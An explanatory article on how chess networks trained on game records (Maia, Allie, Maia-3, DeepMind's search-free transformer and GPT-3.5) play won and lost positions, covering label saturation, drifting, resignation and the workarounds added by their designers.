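# How chess models trained on game records play won and lost positions

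## The models, and why decided positions are informative

A chess model can learn from game records much as a language model learns from text. Its designers train it on positions from stored games to predict the next move, the result, or a chess engine's evaluation of the position. Networks trained this way can be called *game-record predictors*. Most recent ones are transformers, the design behind large language models. They differ from programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from random play and learned from the outcomes of games against itself.

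This training does not reward a network for winning. The trained network can still play, either by making the move it predicts or by choosing the move with the best predicted evaluation. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained one that reached a grandmaster's rating against human opponents without searching through possible continuations. It is unclear whether such a network chooses moves because they raise the chance of a better result or because players like those in its data would make them. The two are hard to tell apart in a balanced game but easier once one side is clearly winning, because people then resign, relax, hurry or set traps, and only some of these help them get a better result.

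### Networks that predict human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine models that predict which move a human of a given strength will make. Chess programmers had long worked instead on which move a player should make. The models are convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point band of ratings, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. A rating, or Elo rating, measures a player's strength from their results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. In the International Chess Federation (FIDE) table, a player who scores 75 percent performs 193 points above the average rating of their opponents. On Lichess, the free site that supplies nearly all the data in this field, the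 mean rating was 1525 when Maia appeared, and one player in ten was rated above 2000.

Maia outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance that the side to move will win. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took the most probable move as the prediction and added no search, because they had found that even a shallow search reduced agreement with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. The best Maia network predicted the human's move in almost 53 percent of positions. Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, matched it in at most 41 percent.

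*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a transformer that treats a game as text. Allie receives both players' ratings, the time control (how much thinking time each player has) and every move so far. It predicts the next move, the time a human would spend on it and the eventual winner. It was trained on 91 million blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Its vocabulary includes a token for resignation (conceding before checkmate), so it assigns a probability to resigning as well as to each legal move. In test games, Allie mostly resigned where the human had.

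*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a transformer that again takes board positions as input. It represents each of the 64 squares separately and receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. It outputs a probability for each move and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. It predicts the human's move in 57.1 percent of test positions, compared with 55.7 percent for Allie without search on the same positions.

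The papers disagree a little about who used move history first, but none disputes that it helps. Monroe and colleagues list Maia as a network without history, while McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe feeding it the previous 12 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and gaining about 3 points. *Otter* (2026), which describes another model of human play, reports that including the last 20 moves added 5.24 points of accuracy over a version that had only the position. Apart from the rules on draws, the best move depends on the position alone, so most of the benefit must come from what earlier moves reveal about the players' plans, their habits and what they tend to miss.

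Clock times are also informative, but these networks mostly lack them. The training data for Maia and Maia-3 left out moves played after either player first fell below 30 seconds. Allie was trained on those moves too, but its input includes only the time control, not the time remaining. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) adds both players' remaining time and recent pace to the input of a network of Maia-3's design. It also adds a separate output for the probability that a human will resign.

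### Networks that predict an engine's evaluations

Stockfish searches through continuations and scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +300 means an advantage worth about three pawns. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran Stockfish 16 on the positions from 10 million Lichess games and collected 15.3 billion evaluations of individual moves. They used a logistic formula to convert each centipawn score into a win percentage from 0 to 100, where 50 is a level position. When Stockfish finds that one side can force checkmate in *k* moves, it outputs mate-in-*k* instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such win as 100 percent, regardless of *k*.

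Training uses only the positions from these people's games, not their moves, results or resignations. The network learns to reproduce the engine's judgment and is usually called an engine-distilled model. Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets: the value of a move in a position, the value of a position, and the single move that Stockfish prefers. The first two give value-trained models, and the third gives an imitation-trained model, which is like Maia except that it imitates an engine.

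All three models receive the position as a FEN string, a line of text that records the pieces, the side to move, castling rights, any *en passant* capture and two counters. One counter tracks the plies since the last capture or pawn move, which is enough to apply the fifty-move rule. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. However, a FEN string holds no earlier positions, so it cannot show threefold repetition. Under FIDE's *Article 9*, the player to move can claim a draw when the same position arises for at least the third time, and the occurrences need not be consecutive. A network that receives only the FEN string can therefore move its pieces back and forth in a completely won game and reach a draw by repetition, with no sign in its input that one was near.

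### Language models that met chess as text

The web has many chess games in PGN, a plain-text format with a header (players, ratings, result) followed by the numbered moves. A language model trained on web text learns to continue such files. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess. He gave the model a header and the moves so far, and used its continuation as the next move. He saw no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, the model earned a rating of 1755 against other programs. Zhang and colleagues found that it matched human moves 53.7 percent of the time, a rate between Maia's and Allie's.

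Carlini's header listed Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and gave the result as a draw. He thought the names and ratings made little difference but did not test this. The result line could matter more in a decided position, because a game marked as a draw is most likely to continue with the winning side failing to win.

| Model | Input | What it learned to predict | Usual choice of move |
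|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Board and previous 12 plies | Human move; chance of winning | Most probable move |
| Allie | Ratings, time control, all moves so far | Human move or resignation; thinking time; result | Sampling, with greedy and search versions |
| Maia-3 | Current board, seven earlier boards, ratings | Human move; win, draw or loss | Most probable move |
| DeepMind's search-free transformer | FEN string | Stockfish's win percentage, or its preferred move | Highest value, or most probable move |
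| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | PGN header and moves so far | Next piece of text | Most probable continuation |

### From output to move

The network gives each move a probability, and the program around it chooses which move to play. The program can always play the most probable move, or it can sample, playing each move with the probability the network gives it. Suppose that 60 percent of players find a winning capture and the other 40 percent make various mistakes. A network that imitates them perfectly will miss the capture in four games out of ten if the program samples, but never if the program always plays the most probable move. So a network can finish won games more reliably than the people it learned from, with no change to its training.

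How a model picks its moves can have a large effect on its strength. Against opponents rated about 1100, the version of Allie that sampled its moves performed at 1134, and the version that always played its top move performed at 1799. Zhang and colleagues also set the rating input to 2500 for the top-move version and to the opponent's rating for the sampled version, so the gap has two causes, and their figures do not separate the two effects.

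Value-trained models need a different rule for choosing moves. If the model predicts values for moves, the program scores every legal move and plays the highest. If it predicts values for positions, the program tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off. Some networks can choose moves by either probability or predicted result. Monroe and colleagues trained one on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, had played against itself. With the same weights, it reached 2374 Elo when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it played the move with the best predicted result.

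Whether a chess player built from a network tries to win therefore depends partly on the rule its programmers added for choosing moves. The highest-value rule explicitly maximises, but it is uncertain whether the values still distinguish moves that make progress from moves that don't when dozens of them score close to 100.

### Win-seeking and conditional imitation

Win-seeking means choosing moves because they raise the chance of a better result. Conditional imitation means choosing the moves that players like those in the data would make, given the position and whatever the input reveals about the players. The distinction also matters in a wider dispute over whether training a system to predict can give it goals. One view is that a network that predicts purposeful people well enough must compute what serves their purposes, and may end up acting on those purposes itself. The other is that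 it produces a likely continuation of the record, whether or not that leads to success. Chess is a narrow case, but it can be checked because the rules define success, an engine can test whether a move preserved a winning position, and millions of games show what people did in similar positions.

Ordinary positions do little to distinguish a model that imitates humans from one that plays to win. Zhang and colleagues gave Allie a search that favours moves leading to better predicted results, while keeping it close to the human move probabilities. Its performance rating against opponents rated about 2500 rose from 2136 to 2528, but its agreement with human moves, the standard measure of imitation, rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. Sharp positions, where one move is far better than the rest, do not help much either. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that both Maia and the self-taught Leela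 matched the human choice more often in these positions, because the best move is often an obvious one such as a recapture.

In a won position many moves keep the win, but a player who wants the point has to choose some that make progress. Conversion, which means turning a won position into a win, can fail through aimless play as well as through blunders. In a lost position, resignation is the clearest sign of what a player cares about. A player who cares only about the result has no reason to resign while the opponent might still blunder or run out of time, but people often resign out of courtesy or to get on with the next game. Other players try a swindle, which means saving or even winning a lost game by setting problems that the opponent gets wrong. Even a failed attempt is evidence of what the player wants. In 1957 David Bronstein, completely lost against Bogdan Śliwa, set one trap after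 another. He was clearly still trying to save the game, though Śliwa avoided every trap and won.

However, a single finished game or trap proves little about a network. The people in the data were mostly trying to win, so a network that imitates them accurately will also deliver checkmate and set traps. A network that fails to win a won position may just be weak at endgames. Better evidence comes from keeping the position the same, or nearly the same, and changing what the input implies about the players.

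Carlini tried this informally. He gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the opening moves of the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on move two. The model replied by bringing out its own king, which is one of the worst replies available but a common one among people who are fooling around. Carlini concluded that "this model is not playing to win". He then took puzzle positions and replaced the moves leading to them with bizarre but legal sequences that reached the same boards. The model solved only about half as many puzzles. It may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and played weakly to match, which would be conditional imitation. Or, as Carlini allowed, the moves may have damaged its internal representation of the board, which could also happen to a model that does play to win.

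Dziwniel and Lu's experiment with the clock is harder to explain in another way. They took positions in which the human had less than 5 percent of the starting time left, and in which humans blundered 11.6 percent of the time. Their network blundered in 11.4 percent of these positions when given the true clock, and in 9.0 percent when given a false one showing plenty of time. Confusion from the false clock is unlikely to have made it play better. The network also does the same computation whatever the clock shows. So it can avoid the extra mistakes it makes with the true clock, and it makes them because people short of time do.

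## What each training target rewards once the game is decided

When one side is clearly winning, some training targets give almost every sensible move the same value, while others still distinguish a move that wins quickly from one that only keeps the win. We can therefore infer a good deal from a model's training target about how it should play decided positions, before looking at its games.

### The win-percentage scale

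Ruoss and colleagues took the formula for their engine-distilled models from Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

*Exploring the python-chess module* notes that the result is an expected score. A value of 75 percent can mean three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws. The result is also not a measured chance for any particular pair of players. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine no longer ties centipawns closely to material, and a score of +100 now means a 50 percent chance of winning. If most of the other games are draws, the expected score at +100 should be near 75 percent, but the Lichess formula gives 59.1 percent.

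The curve flattens as the lead grows. The first 100 centipawns above a level score add 9.1 points, while the step from +1,500 to +1,600 adds only 0.12. This makes no difference to an engine that compares its own scores exactly. According to lecture slides from the University at Buffalo, chess programs can transform their evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. But if a network learns the evaluations only approximately, its errors can easily hide a gap of 0.12 points.

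Ruoss and colleagues divided the scale into 128 equal bins, each 0.78 percentage points wide, and trained the network to predict the bin. The top bin starts at 99.22 percent, or about +1,316 centipawns.

| Stockfish's output | Win percentage | Bin (1 to 128) |
|---|---|---|
| +100 | 59.1 | 76 |
| +300 | 75.1 | 97 |
| +1,000 | 97.5 | 125 |
| +1,316 | 99.2 | 128 |
| +2,000 | 99.9 | 128 |
| Mate in 20 | 100 | 128 |
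| Mate in 3 | 100 | 128 |
| −1,500 | 0.4 | 1 |

A mate in 3, a mate in 20 and a very large lead therefore all fall into one bin. This is saturation, where many different moves receive nearly the same value at the top or bottom of the scale. The bins cause only a small part of it. The labels discard the distance to mate, so all mates would tie at 100 percent even without bins. Ruoss and colleagues also tested a small model with different numbers of bins. It solved 83.0 percent of puzzles with 16 bins, where the top bin starts as low as +735, and 83.8 percent with 128. But puzzles usually have a single correct line, so these scores are weak evidence about positions where dozens of moves win.

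Two details reduce the saturation slightly. First, Ruoss and colleagues spread each label over neighbouring bins during training, and their equations apply this smoothing to the exact percentage. On that reading, a mate puts about 82 percent of its label in the top bin and a lead of +1,316 only about 45 percent, though two mates still get identical labels, however far off they are. Second, Stockfish had only 50 milliseconds to evaluate each move, so it would often miss a distant mate and return an ordinary score. From a position worth +1,000, a move that lets Stockfish find a mate gains 2.5 percentage points, or about three bins. The labels therefore reward progress towards a distant mate, but they don't distinguish between moves once several lead to mates that Stockfish finds.

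The bottom of the scale mirrors the top, with every score below about −1,316 in the lowest bin. Ruoss and colleagues' stated rule for mates does not distinguish between the side to move giving mate and being mated, but their results show that a player about to be mated must have had a label near 0. If the labels had put such a player at 100 percent, their position-value model would have avoided every forced mate, because it chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Instead, it played as well as the move-value model when both learned from 40 million examples.

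A losing player gets the same label whether mate is 2 moves away or 20, so the target doesn't favour moves that hold out longer or give the opponent a chance to go wrong.

### How flat values lead to drifting

The network gives each of the 128 bins a probability, and the program scores the move by the average bin value, weighted by those probabilities. This makes exact ties rare. Suppose the network puts 97 percent of its probability in the top bin for one winning move and 96 percent for another, with the rest in the next bin down. The first move then scores 0.008 points higher, and the program plays it.

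When two moves both force mate, any difference between their predicted values comes from prediction error. The network evaluates each position afresh, so these errors can favour a different plan after the next move. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* gives the example of a king and rook against a lone king, where the model can switch between winning lines without ever delivering mate.

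The errors may not be purely random. A network probably puts less probability in the lower bins for a mate in one than for a distant mate, so the average would slightly favour obvious wins. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reading values from a transformer that used the same formula with 64 bins, and found that the average often separates moves that share the same most probable bin. A program that used only the most probable bin would have many exact ties, since the top bin covers every evaluation above about +1,125. A program that uses averages will probably drift, with a mild bias towards simple wins.

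Even strong evaluators make errors much larger than these differences. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how much Leela's evaluation changed after Leela played its recommended move, which should barely affect the evaluation. The change exceeded 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 19.5 percent of 400,000 positions, even though Leela was searching 400 nodes. A change of 0.05 equals 2.5 points on the win-percentage scale, or more than three bins. Most of those positions were probably not yet decided, and errors should shrink where the curve is flat. But an error a tenth as large would still exceed the gap between +1,500 and +1,600.

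Drifting does little harm if the player never blunders, but small risks add up over a long game. With a 1 percent chance of a blunder on each move, the chance of at least one is about 5 percent over 5 moves and 39 percent over 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

A rate of 1 percent is realistic for a network without search. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested both engines' networks on endgames with three to five pieces, where tablebases (databases of solved endgames) give the true result. Stockfish's network chose a move that gave up the win in 1.47 percent of winning positions, and Leela's did so in 1.32 percent. If every move carried that risk independently, each network would fail to convert about half of all wins that took 50 more moves. The real risk depends heavily on the endgame. Stockfish's network made no mistakes with king and rook against king, but erred in 4.34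 percent of winning positions with bishop and knight against a pawn.

Sadmine and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the theoretical result, so their figures measure blunders but not aimless play. Shuffling a rook back and forth without ever giving away the win would earn a perfect score.

### Drifting does not show that a model has no goal

A model that drifts in a won position may still be trying to win. A player that cares only about its probability of winning, never makes mistakes and does not mind how long the game takes has no reason to prefer a mate in 3 to a mate in 5, because both are certain wins. It can keep putting off the mate as long as the win stays certain. A model that copies players who finish quickly will also finish quickly, even if it has no preference for winning.

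In *Hi... I'm working on engine research*, H. G. Muller, a chess programmer quoted by Munn, argued in January 2026 that exact win probabilities would severely weaken even an engine that searches. Mating with a bishop and knight typically takes some 60 plies, and every position along the way has a win probability of 100 percent unless the stronger side loses a piece. Moves that drive the enemy king toward the right corner therefore score no higher than other moves that keep both pieces. An engine that could not search as far as the mate would avoid losing a piece but otherwise move at random until the fifty-move rule ended the game.

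Indifference to speed does not explain well why a model would let a won position end in a draw under the fifty-move rule, because a perfect player with no preference for faster wins would still make progress before the rule applied. DeepMind's model receives the fifty-move counter as input, so such a draw would mean that its values were wrong as the deadline approached. That would not be surprising, since few human games get that far and the model would have been trained on few examples. A draw by repetition is weaker evidence of wrong values, because the model's input does not include which positions have already occurred.

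Stockfish's evaluations also don't account for the mistakes that the network will make later. A player with a 1 percent chance of spoiling the win on each move should prefer a mate in 3, which succeeds 97.0 percent of the time, to a mate in 5, which succeeds 95.1 percent of the time. A network that learned Stockfish's evaluations perfectly would still overestimate its chances of completing slow wins.

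A program that always plays the highest-valued move is maximising whatever the network has learned. Its drifting is therefore evidence about what the values measure, rather than evidence that it fails to maximise them.

### Labels that reward speed

The simplest remedy is to keep the distance to mate in the label. Haque (2021) uses the standard definition for solved endgames, which is the number of plies to mate if the winning side takes the shortest route and the losing side the longest. In positions with more pieces, a trainer could use Stockfish's own count whenever it finds a mate. A network that learned this label well would choose a mate in 3 over a mate in 5 when winning, and the longest defence when losing. The longest defence against perfect play may still be easy for a human opponent to beat, so this label would not necessarily teach a network to swindle.

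A discount has a similar effect. If each move multiplies the value of a win by 0.99, a mate in 3 is worth 97.0 percent, a mate in 5 is worth 95.1 percent and a mate in 20 is worth 81.8 percent. The first two are now about two and a half bins apart. A player that spoils the win on 1 percent of its moves would have these same chances of winning, so the discount can represent either a preference for faster wins or a rough allowance for future mistakes.

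If the player's real error rate is lower than the discount implies, the discount can make it take needless risks. With a discount of 0.99 per move, an 85 percent chance of a mate in 3 is valued at 82.5 percent, slightly more than a certain mate in 20. A player maximizing only its chance of winning would choose the certain mate. A discount can therefore make a model appear to play more decisively while it wins less often. In a lost position, the discount has no effect unless the designer also grades losses by their length, because a loss valued at 0 is still 0 after multiplying by 0.99.

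Leela's developers kept the win probability and added a separate "moves left" output. Sadmine and colleagues describe it as a prediction of how many plies remain in the game, which the program can use to choose between moves with nearly equal chances of winning. Dietrich Kappe, replying to 123 (2020) in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, described it as a way to steer towards quicker results. He thought Leela's endgame results were already quite good and only the aesthetics were lacking. This fits the argument that training on win probability leaves a program indifferent between quick and slow wins, since Leela could play ugly, roundabout endgames and still win them.

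The prediction of how many moves remain affects play only when the programmer adds a rule that prefers shorter wins. The weight of that rule determines how much winning chance the program will give up for speed. Human games often end in resignation, so a network trained on them would predict the number of moves until the opponent resigns. Choosing moves by that prediction would favour positions that look hopeless to the opponent, whether or not mate was near.

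### Copying an engine's best move

A model trained to imitate an engine learns which move the engine ranks highest, but not by how much. Ruoss and colleagues labeled each position with the legal move that had the highest win percentage, breaking ties arbitrarily. They compared the percentages before sorting them into bins, so a forced mate always beat a material lead, even one worth +2,000. All forced mates tied at 100%, so a mate in 20 could be labeled the best move when a mate in 3 was available.

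What the model learns from such labels depends on how the program broke ties. If it picked at random among ten mating moves, an ideal model would give each a probability of 10 percent. A real model's prediction errors would then determine which move it ranked first, much as they do for a value-trained model. If the program took the first move in a fixed list, the model might learn that order, which is unrelated to the quality of the moves. Neither procedure teaches the model to follow a plan from one move to the next.

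Schultz and colleagues noticed that models can play "aimlessly" when several moves have a win probability of 100 percent. To avoid this, they trained their model to list moves with their values and then name the best move, using Stockfish's own choice as the label. Stockfish ranks shorter mates above longer ones, so its choice keeps information that the win percentages lose. The network can therefore learn to finish games without a separate target for speed. Its play would look purposeful because it copies Stockfish, just as a human-move predictor's would because it copies people.

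In a lost position, the engine move that a model is trained to copy is usually the one with the least bad evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues' labels become arbitrary again once every move allows a forced mate, whereas Stockfish itself would normally choose a move that delays the mate. Neither kind of label gives a move credit for setting a trap that Stockfish would detect.

### Predicting human moves

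A human-move predictor scores better the more probability it gives to the move a person made. If ten moves all keep a certain win but 70 percent of players push the passed pawn, the target still strongly favours pushing the pawn, so it does not saturate in the same way. People usually know some method for finishing a game, and the moves used as labels tend to follow it. A model that receives earlier moves can also use them to identify the plan under way and continue it.

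Training a model to predict the recorded move also rewards it for predicting mistakes. A model that imitates a player who often stalemates a lone king should often do so too, at least if the program samples its moves. How well the model converts won positions also depends on which ones appear in the data, because games in which the loser resigned early contain no later moves.

A model can resign only if its designers made resignation one of its outputs. A perfect predictor with that output would resign when similar players do, given what its input reveals about their strength and the time control. It would resign even in positions with some chance of a draw if those players did. A model without that output has to play on to mate, so doing so isn't evidence of a preference.

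In a lost position, the model should set traps about as often as similar players do if the program samples moves from the model's probabilities. If 30 percent of players set a trap and 40 percent make a routine recapture, a program that always plays the most probable move will recapture every time. A model that never sets traps in play may therefore still have learned how often players set them.

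### Predicting results

A network trained on the results of human games estimates how often players like those in its training data win, draw or lose from a position. Unlike Stockfish's evaluation, this estimate accounts for the mistakes people make later. Mating with bishop and knight is a certain win in theory, but many players fail at it, so the network should rate it below an easy queen ending. If the program picks the move with the best predicted result, it should head for wins that people find easy.

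Muller argued that an engine learning from its own results at first wins more often when mate is close, so it learns to value those positions more highly and can then steer towards them from further away. As the engine improves, the difference in value between near and distant positions shrinks until it is too small to follow reliably. Muller suggested that distant positions might settle at about 90 percent, rather than rising to match near ones, because the engine would still fail to win 10 percent of them.

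The predicted result of a human game can also level off near 100 percent, at a point that depends on the players. Strong players rarely fail to win when they are a rook ahead, and their opponents often resign, so the prediction should approach 100 percent much sooner for them than for beginners. Training may do more to reward a model for distinguishing a clean win from a messy one when its input indicates that both players are weak.

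In lost positions, game results are the

best prediction target for finding swindles. Two moves may both lose to Stockfish while one of them beats far more human opponents, and only results from fallible players reflect that difference. Predicting wins, draws and losses separately, as Leela and Maia-3 do, also helps. A 99 percent expected score may mean 99 wins and 1 loss in 100 games or 98 wins and 2 draws, and the difference matters to a player who needs to avoid losing.

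A program that chooses the move with the best predicted result could pick one that is typical of players who win but does not help it win. Suppose strong players favour a certain quiet move in lost positions and later save many of those games because they are strong. A network that does not know the players' ratings could value the move highly just because strong players tend to make it. Adding ratings to the input reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a move can also reflect the player's mood, remaining time or effort.

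The table gives the behaviour to expect if each network learns its target well. The entries for the engine-value and result targets are for a program that plays the move with the best value.

| Training target | Won position | Resignation | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's win percentage | Usually keeps the win but may drift, with a mild bias towards obvious wins | Never, unless a programmer adds a threshold | Hardly distinguishes between losing moves; traps occur by accident |
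| Engine's win percentage with distance to mate, a discount or a moves-left rule | Heads for a quick finish, sometimes at a cost in certainty | Never, unless a programmer adds a threshold | Prolongs the game if the designer also grades losses by length |
| Engine's best move, with ties between mates broken arbitrarily | Prefers a mate to a material lead but may drift between mates | Never | Resists until every move allows a forced mate, then plays arbitrarily |
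| Engine's best move, as the engine chose it | Finishes as the engine would, apart from copying errors | Never | Copies the engine's defence, without aiming at human weaknesses |
| Human move | Converts about as often as similar players if it samples; often more reliably if it plays the most probable move | When similar players would, if resignation is among the outputs | Sets traps about as often as similar players if it samples; otherwise only where a trap is the most common move |
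| Human result | Heads for positions that similar players usually win | Never, unless a programmer adds a threshold | Heads for positions from which similar players often escape |

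## An engine-distilled transformer that fails to finish won games

DeepMind's search-free transformer could outplay strong humans and then play aimlessly in a won position. Ruoss and colleagues called this "indecisiveness in the face of overwhelming victory". They reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose some of the moves at the end of the game, so the bot's results are weak evidence of how well the network finishes games by itself.

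### How the models were trained and compared

The training games date from February 2023. About 530 million positions remained after Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates. Stockfish evaluated each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which would take about 24 years in total without parallel processing.

The three main models have 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ruoss and colleagues entered them in a tournament with other programs, let them play on Lichess and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. They calibrated the tournament ratings by setting the largest model's rating to 2299, its Lichess rating against bots.

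| Player | Tournament rating | Lichess rating against bots | Lichess rating against humans | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M model | 2025 | 2054 | – | 88.9% |
| 136M model | 2259 | 2156 | – | 94.5% |
| 270M model | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Leela's value network, no search | 2418 | 2318 | – | 95.9% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | – | 99.8% |

All three of these models predict the values of moves. To compare training targets, Ruoss and colleagues also trained small models to predict the value of a position or Stockfish's best move. When trained on the same games, the move-value model was rated 235 points above the position-value model and 492 above the best-move model. Much of that lead came from more data, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves, each with a label. When each model was trained on 40 million examples, the move-value and position-value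 models were within 12 points of each other and about 250 points above the best-move model.

Ruoss and colleagues mainly blamed the best-move model's weakness on how little information its labels hold. The arbitrary choice between forced mates could also have kept it from finishing some won games. The ratings do not show whether it was weaker before or after reaching winning positions.

### A mate in 3 passed over for a mate in 5

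In one game, the 9M model played White against a human with a blitz rating of 2145. It could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6, but it played a knight check on d6, which forced mate in five. Other moves also won. Both checks fell in the top bin, so the bins did not distinguish the faster mate from the slower one.

Choosing a slower mate does no harm if the player then carries it out. After the check on d6 and the best defence, White has a mate in four. But the model scores the new board from scratch, and a move that begins a different mate, perhaps six moves long, may score a fraction of a point higher. The distance to mate can therefore increase, and meanwhile the game may end in a draw, or the model may blunder and even lose.

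Ruoss and colleagues described this play as somewhat random and said the bot could throw away a win, for example, through an unlucky random choice of move. However, their Lichess bots chose moves at random only during the first five moves of a game, and then always played the highest-valued move. In most won positions, the changes of plan must therefore come from small errors in the values. A bot that always plays its top move can also get stuck in a loop. If it returns to an earlier position, it will probably make the same choice again, since only the move counters in its input have changed.

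The bot drifts mainly because its training labels barely differ between winning moves. Ruoss and colleagues also pointed out that it has no knowledge of its past moves, but a player can finish a won game without memory. A tablebase that stores the distance to mate, for example, uses only the current position, and each move it recommends brings mate closer. Memory would help the bot if training taught it to continue the plan it had started.

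A larger network might not solve the problem. It would blunder less often, but as it learned the labels more accurately, its values for different mates would move closer together. The published example comes from the smallest model, and Ruoss and colleagues do not report how often any of their models failed to win a won position.

### The two workarounds

Ruoss and colleagues added two rules to the program that turns the network's values into moves. Under one rule, the program keeps a record of the game and checks whether a move would produce the same position for the third time. If so, it replaces the network's value for that move with 50 percent, the value of a draw.

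A winning bot will then usually play something else, while a losing bot will take the draw because all its other moves are worth less than 50 percent. Both choices are sensible, but the programmers supplied the reasoning. The rule checks only the bot's own next move, so the opponent can still complete a repetition with the reply. It also doesn't help the bot make progress, because a bot forced out of one loop can start another.

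The repetition rule hardly affects the claim that the bot plays without search. The program has to keep a record of the game and compute the position each move leads to, but it looks no further ahead.

The other workaround uses Stockfish. If the network scores all five of its top moves above 99 percent, which corresponds to an advantage of about +1,248 centipawns, the bot checks with Stockfish that all five really are above 99 percent. If they are, the bot plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish's choices, unlike the network's, should bring mate closer with each move. The bot still cannot play the quickest mate if that move is not among the network's top five.

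The network still chooses its own move in any position where fewer than five moves score above 99 percent. That includes winning endgames with a smaller advantage, and positions where only two or three moves keep a decisive lead. Having fewer good moves gives the network fewer ways to play without making progress, but two are enough for it to move back and forth.

In the mate example, Stockfish would have chosen the check on h6 if this rule had been active, the check had been among the network's top five moves, and all five had passed the 99 percent test. So either the 9M model was playing without Stockfish's help, or at least one of the other two conditions was not met.

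The Stockfish rule affects the claim of play without search, since a searching engine picks the moves in many of the positions where the network is most likely to stop making progress. The puzzle scores are unaffected, because they only compare the model's moves with known solutions, but the ratings from complete games reflect the network and Stockfish together. Ruoss and colleagues do not report how often Stockfish took over or how the bot would have been rated without it, so it is unclear how many of the bot's wins the network could have finished alone.

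### The gap between 2895 and 2299

The 270M model earned its rating of 2299 in 228 games, nearly all of them against other bots. Ruoss and colleagues then made it decline challenges from bots, and it reached 2895 in 174 games against humans. They suggested three reasons for the difference:

- Humans tend to resign when the model has an overwhelming advantage, whereas many bots play on and give it more chances to fail.
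- Humans and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the same rating may stand for different strengths in the two groups.
- The model makes occasional tactical mistakes, and other bots may punish them more severely than humans do.

Ruoss and colleagues did not test any of these directly, but rough arithmetic suggests that resignation can explain only a small part of the gap. Under the standard Elo formula, a player should score about 97 percent against an opponent rated 596 points lower, and 50 percent against an equal one. If the model was a 2895 player by the bots' standards and only its failure to finish games held it at 2299, it would have had to turn nearly all its wins against 2299-rated bots into draws, or about half of them into losses. That is hard to believe, because it had Stockfish's help in the most one-sided positions.

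Differences between the two groups of players could explain much more. Ruoss and colleagues could have checked this by having one engine of fixed strength play both groups, but their table gives Stockfish and Leela ratings only against bots. Some evidence supports the explanation based on tactical mistakes. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most of the model's losses to bots resulted from a single blunder that the opponent refuted. This is weak evidence about conversion, because a failure to finish a won game would more often lead to a draw. Measuring the effect of resignation would require counting how often the model reached a winning position against each kind of opponent, and how often it then won.

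When a human resigns a lost game, the model gets a full point without having to deliver mate. Ratings against humans are therefore a poor measure of how well the model wins won positions, even if resignation explains little of this gap.

### What the published games show

Ruoss and colleagues printed seven complete games, chosen to illustrate the model's style. The model won five, drew one and lost one. None of the five wins reached checkmate, so the model did not have to finish the game in any of them. The shortest win ended on move 19 and the longest on move 45. One opponent stopped on move 30, when about to lose a bishop. The moves alone do not show whether these opponents resigned or ran out of time.

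In the lost game, the model lost a piece after a mistaken bishop capture on move 21 and played on until its opponent checkmated it on move 61. It had no way to resign, so playing on for forty moves is not evidence that it was still trying to save the game.

The drawn game lasted 134 moves, and Ruoss and colleagues do not discuss its strange ending. The model appears to have played Black, since the pawn sacrifice that the masters describe was Black's. By move 130 Black had a rook against a bishop, with no pawns on the board. This endgame is usually a draw, but the side with the rook can keep trying to win at little risk. On move 133 Black put the rook where the white king could take it. After the capture, White had a king and bishop against a bare king, so neither side could give mate.

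Flat labels could explain this too. If Stockfish scored both endgames close to zero, both would have a label near 50 percent, and a small error in the network's values could make giving up the rook look best. A player who wanted to win would have kept the rook and waited for the opponent to make a mistake. This is only one game, and the network may have misevaluated the position. Still, it suggests that labels based on engine evaluations can hide practical winning chances in drawn positions as well as progress in won ones.

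In another game, the model, again playing Black, gave up a rook for a knight on move 18 because its values favoured Black. Stockfish's evaluation favoured White, and the masters agreed with it. One move later, the model's values favoured White too. The position was still undecided, so this reversal mattered far more than a difference of a fraction of a point between two forced mates.

### Critics and the revised paper

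Goldberg (2024) argued that Ruoss and colleagues' choice of input and labels made grandmaster play impossible in some simple positions. His example was two rooks against a lone king, a textbook win in which he thought the model could move its rooks around forever. He wrote that the model has no notion of a plan and no way to avoid this behaviour.

Goldberg is right that the labels are flat, but he overstates the result. The labels still reward some progress towards distant mates, and the fifty-move rule would stop the rooks from moving aimlessly forever. He also did not test how often the model fails in this endgame.

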